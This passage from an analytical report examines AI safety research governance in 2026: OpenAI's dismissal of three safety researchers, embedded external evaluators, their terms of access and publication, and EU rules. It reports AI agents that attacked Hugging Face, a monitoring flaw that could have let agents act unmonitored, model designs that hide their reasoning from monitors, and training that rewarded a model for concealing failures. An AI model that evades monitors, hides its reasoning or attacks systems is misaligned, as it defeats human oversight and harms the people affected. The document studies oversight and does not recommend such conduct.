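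OpenAI's economists made a similar complaint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who went to METR. He wrote in his farewell message that the team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to Windows Central.

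Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). That growth doesn't answer the complaint, because a larger team can still publish fewer unwelcome results. But Cunningham's charge is also hard for outsiders to test, because it concerns the direction of a team rather than what happened to a particular paper.

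OpenAI published awkward findings from its trial with MIT, so it doesn't suppress all such results. Google DeepMind published less after 2023, but that doesn't show whether it held back any safety results.

Publication rules probably affect more research than the papers that reviewers block. A researcher who expects a fight over publishing a study of job losses may choose another subject. If nobody does the study, even a court with full access to the company's files would find nothing to release.

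### Good reasons for secrecy

Some safety research would be dangerous to publish in full. For example, a study of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might itself contain useful instructions. Deciding what is too dangerous to release is difficult, and companies revise their decisions. According to The Decoder, Altman warned in 2019 against releasing all of GPT-2 because it was supposedly too dangerous, then gave the public far more capable models for free a few years later.

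Companies also have to worry about spies and competitors. Shortly before the October dismissals, police arrested a Saudi man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A rival that learned the internal design, or architecture, of a new model could save years of work. When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR access like an employee's, it told its staff to share information with METR, except for architectures, because they had a high risk of leaking.

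Secrecy also conflicts with safety research most directly over model architecture. Developers currently catch much misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. A new design could let a model do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down, which might make it both more capable and harder to monitor. Outside researchers would then need to know about the design more than anything else, but it would also be a valuable trade secret.

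A company can partly solve this problem by publishing how well people can monitor a model without publishing how it built the model. OpenAI has released some of its tests for this, so it evidently thinks outsiders can study the question without its designs. But outsiders can learn little about an unannounced model from one company's test results, and researchers who want to prevent a risky design have to discuss it before a company adopts it.

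### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three researchers while they were trying to have that discussion. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal feature, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to read models' reasoning. Its co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from several developers. In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies discussed model designs that would write down fewer of their reasoning steps. Greenblatt, who would soon help investigate the Hugging Face attack, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and by August had written a similar proposal with colleagues. He says he discussed his group's proposal with a board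 member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised the two to speak.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR might get too little access.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". The company nevertheless began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically, and a week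 later OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI gave only general reasons for the dismissals. In a statement on 1 October, it accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures (quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Early reports said they had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety organisation, and later reports pointed to Greenblatt as the suspected recipient. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own account, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

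According to the researchers, OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation for their dismissal. Korbak says a manager told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruitment work and had asked the company to remove it, but then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported this at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

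All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and they and Greenblatt deny being The Information's source. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. If the messages no longer exist, neither side can use them as evidence.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the rules that the three allegedly broke or the further breach of trust. TechCrunch asked about the policies and circumstances but got no direct answer, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of the company but accepts that it might have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were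 justified or the stated reasons were a pretext.

The circumstantial evidence is mixed. The researchers say nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for a slowdown across the industry (The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*). In September Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but glad he was allowed to say so. So the company tolerated a lot of open criticism. But most people who sign a petition don't also help outside investigators or try to restrict the design of future models, and those actions could harm a company far more than a critical post.

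### Whether other employees are now afraid

In an open letter on 8 October, the three said the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak says colleagues have told him they now fear talking to outside groups. OpenAI replies that it encourages critical debate and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. These are second-hand accounts of fear from people in a dispute with the company, so they are weak evidence of how widespread it is. But a chilling effect is plausible, because similar stories about colleagues deterred the scientists Kempner interviewed.

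The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models and support open discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. A more specific request was for rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. Such rules would help even if the company never explains the dismissals, because employees who know which facts are secret can talk more freely about the rest.

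The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to exclude outsiders. OpenAI still signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, although critics thought the access too limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition from one of the four, Apollo Research, which can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees can still tell an assessor which records to ask for, so their willingness to talk matters a great deal.

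### How insiders help outsiders

Employees often know whether their company never studied a question or studied it and hid the answer, and some know which requests their managers refused. Without Kahn's sources, the public would have had little reason to doubt that the Superalignment team was getting its compute.

His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the shares they had earned. OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees to criticise the company or even acknowledge the ban, and allowed it to take back their shares if they did either. After Vox exposed these terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. A single news story had led OpenAI to remove one obstacle to disclosure.

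Soon afterwards, seven former and four current OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" open letter, asking AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, support open criticism and let employees warn the public without retaliation. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety before release (Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*).

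The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were unregulated (The Verge Today). A researcher who saw managers starve a safety team of chips, for example, might have no crime to report. (Some newer laws address this gap.)

The dismissals of 2026 exposed another weakness in the letter's demands. A company can sincerely allow employees to raise concerns and still dismiss them for how they handled the information behind those concerns. OpenAI had faced this dispute before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three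 outside researchers. If a whistleblowing policy doesn't define confidential information, the employer decides what counts as confidential.

Insiders' accounts can have effects long after they appear. In 2025 two non-profit watchdogs combined them with legal documents and press reports in "The OpenAI Files", which called for reforms to the company's leadership and oversight (Fortune (2025)). The Democrats' letter of 29 October 2026 asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. It also asked OpenAI eleven sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns. The members wanted answers by 13 November, but a letter, unlike a subpoena, can't force a company to answer.

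### Staff and money that moved towards safety

Anthropic moved resources in the other direction in August 2026, when it transferred about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That was six times as many people as OpenAI reassigned when it closed the Superalignment team. Most of this work is probably not research, because the engineers mainly apply existing methods to stop intruders from stealing models, keep services running and control who can see users' data.

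Some of the engineers' work could become research. For example, they would be answering an open question if they investigated how agents escape from a sandbox and recorded the results so that others could check them. Otherwise, the transfer is more a change in company practice than a new study. Stricter privacy controls could even make some neglected research harder, such as work on dependence that requires access to users' conversations.

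Altman told reporters in September 2026 that OpenAI was investing more in safety, security, alignment and monitoring, and that this would let it keep improving its models' capabilities. The investment may be large, but that motive gives OpenAI more reason to work on problems that block its next model than on slow harms to users, which rarely block one.

OpenAI has also paid for research it doesn't control, through a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI created for independent work. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used as the cost of a human researcher, the grant would buy 50,000 hours, or about 25 people for a year. That is roughly the size of the Superalignment team, with nothing left for chips. OpenAI says that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and its own team had lacked compute too.

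## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Even with a grant, an independent researcher needs a developer's permission to study its unreleased models or training records. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by November 2026 both had made agreements with outside organisations. What these evaluators can find out depends on what they may see, whom they may question and what they may publish.

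### What each level of access lets an outsider study

Suppose a researcher suspects that an AI agent hides its mistakes from its users. With an ordinary account, she can give the agent tasks and compare its reports with what it did. A few clear cases would prove the problem exists. But she sees only her own conversations, so she can't tell how often the agent does this with other users, and the company may replace the model halfway through her study.

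A programming interface lets her software send requests directly to a model, so she can repeat a test thousands of times and measure how often the agent hides a mistake on the tasks she has written. Without the model's raw chain of thought, though, she will struggle to distinguish a lie from an error that the model did not detect. She can also test only the models that the company sells. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that the public could not use.

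Some outside evaluators get the final version of a model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes teams that used their own methods to test GPT-5 for deception, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory experiments. Findings at this stage can still delay a release or lead to new safeguards. But training is over by then, and testers who have only the finished model can observe its behavior without learning what caused it.

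Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, help show when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI models, reports in *Scheming research* that it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints in July 2026. If an agent hid 2% of its mistakes at one checkpoint and 15% at the next, something in the training between them probably caused the increase. An evaluator would need the training tasks and rewards to find out what.

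Those are in the company's internal records, along with transcripts, test results and monitoring alerts. Records can also show what the company knew and when, which no test of a model can reveal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Somebody has to select the records, though, and in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was useless for estimating how many agents had taken part.

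Employees know about things that nobody wrote down, such as a test the team dropped or a result that people argued over. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that safety staff see risks first and rely on outside experts to work out how to address them. But employees may be mistaken, loyal or afraid, and none of them can answer a question that the company never studied.

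A company wants to protect its model and training data, while an evaluator may want to hide its test questions so that nobody can train the model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls it a "mutual privacy problem" when each party needs information that the other wants to keep private. Embedding an evaluator in the company solves only the company's half of this problem, because the model stays on the company's premises but the evaluator's tests have to go there too.

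### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

Researchers who test a public product without the company's permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Developers would promise not to take legal action over such research or suspend accounts for it, as long as the researchers followed certain rules, such as those for reporting flaws. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

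The proposal did not become a general rule. Researchers also sought to exempt this kind of testing from the US law against breaking digital locks, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. The office reasoned that many of the obstacles came from companies' terms and account bans, which the exemption would not have removed. Two and a half years after the proposal, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) still asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, this time for evaluators whom the companies had invited in.

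A safe harbour would protect any competent researcher, including those the company dislikes. Embedding gives much deeper access, but only to a few organisations the company has accepted. The signatories wanted embedding to supplement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

### The September pledges and the five conditions

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly and pledging to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do this too, giving evaluators "employee-like access". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few entities control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

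Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several people from METR and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. They set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings.
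2. Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and speak to the company's board without interference. The company should have a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
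4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and funding that will survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who assess comparable risks, and be able to talk to staff one to one. Companies may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

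On the day of the letter, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards and look for signs that models were misaligned. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to watch models in training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

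On paper, that access comes close to the fifth condition, but the partnership does much worse on the first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. The letter allows payment that doesn't depend on the findings, but it rules out other significant business. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but a damning report could also hurt a business in which it has a stake.

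Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working out many of the details, and that nobody had settled how to fund such work. In the long run, it wanted governments or a pooled fund to provide the money, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It was talking to METR about an arrangement that METR would fund. In October, it agreed to give METR access similar to an employee's, excluding model architectures.

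David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Those benefits matter less than a fee would, but much of METR's work depends on them.

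Other developers made vaguer promises. In signing the White House Accord of September, a voluntary agreement covered in the next section, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A company could meet that pledge by giving the evaluator anything from a week with a finished model to a permanent desk beside the training team.

### METR's proposal and OpenAI's agreements

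OpenAI had already tried a form of embedding. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what it removed.

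In October METR proposed a much fuller assessment of whether a developer's agents were aligned, to establish the worst those agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted independent researchers to have, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the training code and the simulated environments in which the company trains and tests its agents. An evaluator could then change part of the training and see the effect, instead of only reading about what the company did.

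On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the passages from OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, and press reports. A dash means these sources don't give the term.

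| | Apollo Research (OpenAI) | Goodfire (OpenAI) | METR (OpenAI) | Transluce (OpenAI) | Accenture (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Whether models could secretly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitors | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Model behaviour, alignment and safeguards |
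| Duration | Four months, six people | — | — | Six weeks from early December | Open; investment planned over five years |
| Systems seen | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems | Internals of models | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | "Comparable to an employee's" |
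| Staff contact | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | — | — | Approved researchers | Direct |
| Publication | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | After redaction of confidential information | Own report, after redaction; nothing on internal-only models | No settled rules |
| Payment | — | — | None, by METR's policy | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Anthropic pays |

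The four assessments at OpenAI differ in independence as well as subject. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's looks much like contract work, since it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that might be worth billions to OpenAI is still a questionable choice for an independent evaluator.

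Transluce published the most detailed terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, but can screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. This comes close to the demand in the letter for direct communication with the board.

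The ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes well beyond the redactions the letter would allow. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public will learn nothing about it from the report. The ban would also have covered the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

### How Apollo would publish something an employee said

To illustrate Apollo's terms, suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a set of training tasks accidentally rewarded a model for concealing failed steps. The team fixed the tasks, but only after the model had trained on them for a week. This bears directly on the first of the four claims Apollo will assess, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls.

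If the engineer is on the approved list, Apollo and the engineer can talk freely. If an engineer who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, and the engineer may then decide to say nothing.

After the conversation, Apollo still can't publish what it heard. It could look for proof in the training data and intervention records that OpenAI has agreed to provide. If it finds the faulty tasks there, it no longer has to rely on what the engineer said. Otherwise, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the engineer's statement is true.

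If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can report that some tasks rewarded concealment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, such as how the tasks worked, even if they are the evidence for Apollo's conclusion. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because the finding is embarrassing. Apollo can explain how the missing details affect its conclusions and how well readers can judge them.

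If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement and Apollo has no other proof, the finding stays out of the report. Apollo can say that it asked OpenAI for an attestation, that OpenAI declined, and that Apollo therefore can't be sure about the first claim. A reader would know that something was in question, but not that it concerned a week of faulty training.

The rule is reasonable in that engineers get things wrong, and a report full of office rumours would be worth little. But it leaves the company to decide on the statements that only its own staff can support. OpenAI also learns from the request for an attestation that somebody talked. If only three engineers knew about the faulty tasks, OpenAI could probably guess which of them it was. It had dismissed three researchers the month before in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

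### Approved contacts and no internal messages

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. An ordinary employee without Slack who could discuss company matters only with approved colleagues would find it hard to do the job. NPR reported that Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

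Internal messages matter most for research that a company did and then ignored. Transcripts from June, for example, would have shown an evaluator the agents' messages to each other, but not the staff's advice to let the test continue. Interviews might have revealed that advice if the evaluator knew whom to ask and OpenAI had approved that person.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

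The claim about standards is partly right. Anthropic had made the same claim in September, and no regulator or industry body had set binding rules. But the AI Evaluator Forum had published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its working conditions. Altman had also set a standard by promising employee-like access. OpenAI now links the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

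OpenAI has better reasons for caution than the lack of a standard. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters reported in October that companies worry evaluators could take secrets to a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore includes rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Slack also holds product plans and private conversations unrelated to safety. That is a reason to keep evaluators out of some channels, but a weak reason to keep them out of the channels where staff discuss training runs and safety tests.

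Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not agreed on the details. If OpenAI extends the approved lists and lets Transluce report on internal-only models, the 2026 limits will look like caution about a first attempt.

### Access is not evidence

An evaluator with full access may still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. The tests themselves are part of the problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make sure that results are informative outside the test settings. In the same article, Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex, and called the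 testing of several agents together "a mess".

One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim covers everything the models did, which is more than anyone can read. If a model tries to evade its controls in one of every 100,000 sessions, and evaluators read 10,000 sessions at random, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt. To do better, they must rely on OpenAI's monitors to pick out suspicious sessions, so their results depend on how good those monitors are. Apollo plans to assess that too, by asking whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

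It is easier to prove that a safeguard fails. The METR and Redwood researchers who spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards. On the scale in the first section, this is independent evidence followed by a change in practice, and it took only two visiting researchers. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and the public can't check the findings in detail because it has only the summary.

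The amount of material is another obstacle. The Hugging Face investigators used AI agents to read the transcripts, but the agents were unreliable. Six people from Apollo will have four months, much more time than three people had in August. But they also have to cover training, testing and internal use, so they will probably need AI agents too.

### Who chooses the questions

OpenAI set much of the agenda before it chose the assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. The November agreements concentrate on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. METR has the most freedom because it can set its own priorities and decide what to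 search for, but it must work within one training run and with the access OpenAI has agreed to.

Outsiders helped to put these important questions on the agenda. Apollo has called for independent assessments of training runs, and Apollo and METR will now examine how training shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI had kept that subject to itself, and the August investigation could not cover it, but outsiders gained access within three months.

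It was also a question that OpenAI needed to answer. A company benefits from having outsiders look for problems when it has paused its largest training run until it has better evidence of alignment. It has less reason to invite them to study whether long conversations make users dependent on its chatbot. None of the five assessments in the table deals with that, and adding assessors or giving them deeper access would not change it.

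An evaluator could still ask, and Transluce has some leverage because it has the right to publish requests that are refused, and a refusal to let anyone study a known risk would look bad. Its ability to contact the board committee directly may also help. An organisation with its own funding can afford to walk away, while one that depends on the company's fees may be unable to.

However, evaluators want to be invited back. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted that not wanting to discourage companies had affected some of their drafting. Several Transluce leaders signed the September letter, but Transluce then accepted terms that fell short of it. This was probably sensible, because it would otherwise have learned nothing, and it was open about the shortfall. Still, OpenAI was able to get respected evaluators on terms well below what they had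 called a minimum.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the best sign so far that an evaluator can embarrass the company it evaluates. It described how Anthropic was using AI to develop new models faster, and NPR reports that it led some people to call for new regulation. But Anthropic's own risk report had already discussed automated research, and METR had published a review of that discussion in May. The November report therefore shows that METR could publish an unwelcome assessment of a risk Anthropic had already discussed, which is easier than getting access to study one it hadn't.

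Even the September letter would not be enough for research on psychological harm, because that research needs users' own records and the fifth condition lets companies withhold sensitive customer data. The letter's signatories cite a mental health evaluation by Transluce as an early use of the AEF-1 standard, so evaluators are interested in the subject.

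## Laws that require risk research, audits or data access

Evaluators invited by a company can study only what it agrees to show them. Legislators can require a company to study a risk, publish what is known about it, admit an auditor, or give researchers data, whether or not the company agrees.

Suppose legislators want to know whether months of conversation with a chatbot make people lonelier. If they order developers to study loneliness, somebody has to run the study. If they only order developers to publish their findings, a company that never looked has nothing to publish. An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, and if the standard leaves out loneliness, the company passes. If universities have a right to usage records, they can do the study themselves. Only a duty to study and a duty to share data directly produce new knowledge. Publication and audits help with research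 that a company has withheld or ignored. (Some outside evaluators also run experiments of their own, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI's monitors, but then they are studying a risk rather than auditing.)

| Rule | Study a risk | Publish findings | Admit an outside assessor | Give researchers data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Summaries, where needed | Yes, with two exemptions | Models, but not users' records |
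| California's SB 53 | By the company's own published method | Summaries | No, but the company must disclose any outsiders' role | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Monitoring in a few areas | No | Yes | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for the largest online services | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The risks that the EU code names

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect society as a whole). The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't prove compliance, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

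Every signatory must assess four risks: that a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack; that people could lose the ability to direct it or shut it down; that it could enable large-scale cyberattacks; and that it could manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives examples, including risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. But the company judges which of these its model poses. It may be able to use the legal definition to exclude some, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that older and weaker chatbots also make people dependent, so dependence doesn't qualify. A regulator could reply that a better model holds more convincing conversations for longer, and the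 code doesn't settle which of them is right.

A chatbot that harms one isolated user at a time fits the named risk of manipulation poorly, even though that risk sounds close to what the families suing OpenAI describe. The rules address individual cases mainly after harm has occurred. A company must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, even indirectly, and serious harm to someone's mental health within 15. Over time these reports could give regulators a collection of cases, but not the comparison group they would need to tell whether the chatbot was the cause.

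In July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the code listed two multi-agent behaviors as possible sources of systemic risk, a tendency to collude with other AI systems and a tendency to come into conflict with them. The Commission could not enforce the rules until three weeks after the attack ended, so the attack provides little evidence of how well the code works with a regulator behind it. It does suggest that naming a risk in a document the company has signed is not enough to prevent it.

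### Methods and outside evaluators

Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The testing requirement is unusual because it calls for research on questions that can't be listed in advance. The suggested methods include model organisms, as well as surveys and interviews about a model's effects on vulnerable people. The suggested safeguards include quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour and techniques for making groups of agents safe. The code therefore includes several of the topics that Delaney and Guest found neglected, but only as examples, so a company can comply without working on them.

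The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. That suits tests of a model's capabilities much better than studies of its effects on people. OpenAI and MIT's trial on loneliness lasted four weeks, which would take up all 20 days and leave no time to recruit participants or analyse the results.

Before a company releases a model, both its own staff and independent outsiders must evaluate it. Samwald and colleagues define "independent" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company may skip the outside evaluation if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It may also skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, meaning that it scores no higher on simple benchmarks, raises no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences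 that would make it riskier.

A weakness of the second exemption is that the older model need not have been assessed by the code's methods. It can be any model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a risk has been neglected, the company may lack such grounds only because too little research has been done.

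After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, including the chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. But the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and it does not have to give them access to its users' conversations.

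### What a developer may leave out

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets far more information than the public. By the time a company puts a model on the European market, it must normally give the office a report with all the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each evaluation. The report should also cover changes that affect safeguards, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that becomes harder for people to read. The office can therefore learn about such a change officially even if outside researchers do not. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were trying to discuss this subject with outsiders before OpenAI dismissed them.

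The public gets a summary, and only if publishing it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose release would weaken its safeguards.

Another gap is that the report isn't due until a model goes on sale, and the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never sold. The duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life, and companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The regulator may therefore learn of an accident involving an unreleased model before it learns of research that could have prevented it.

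### The Commission's first requests

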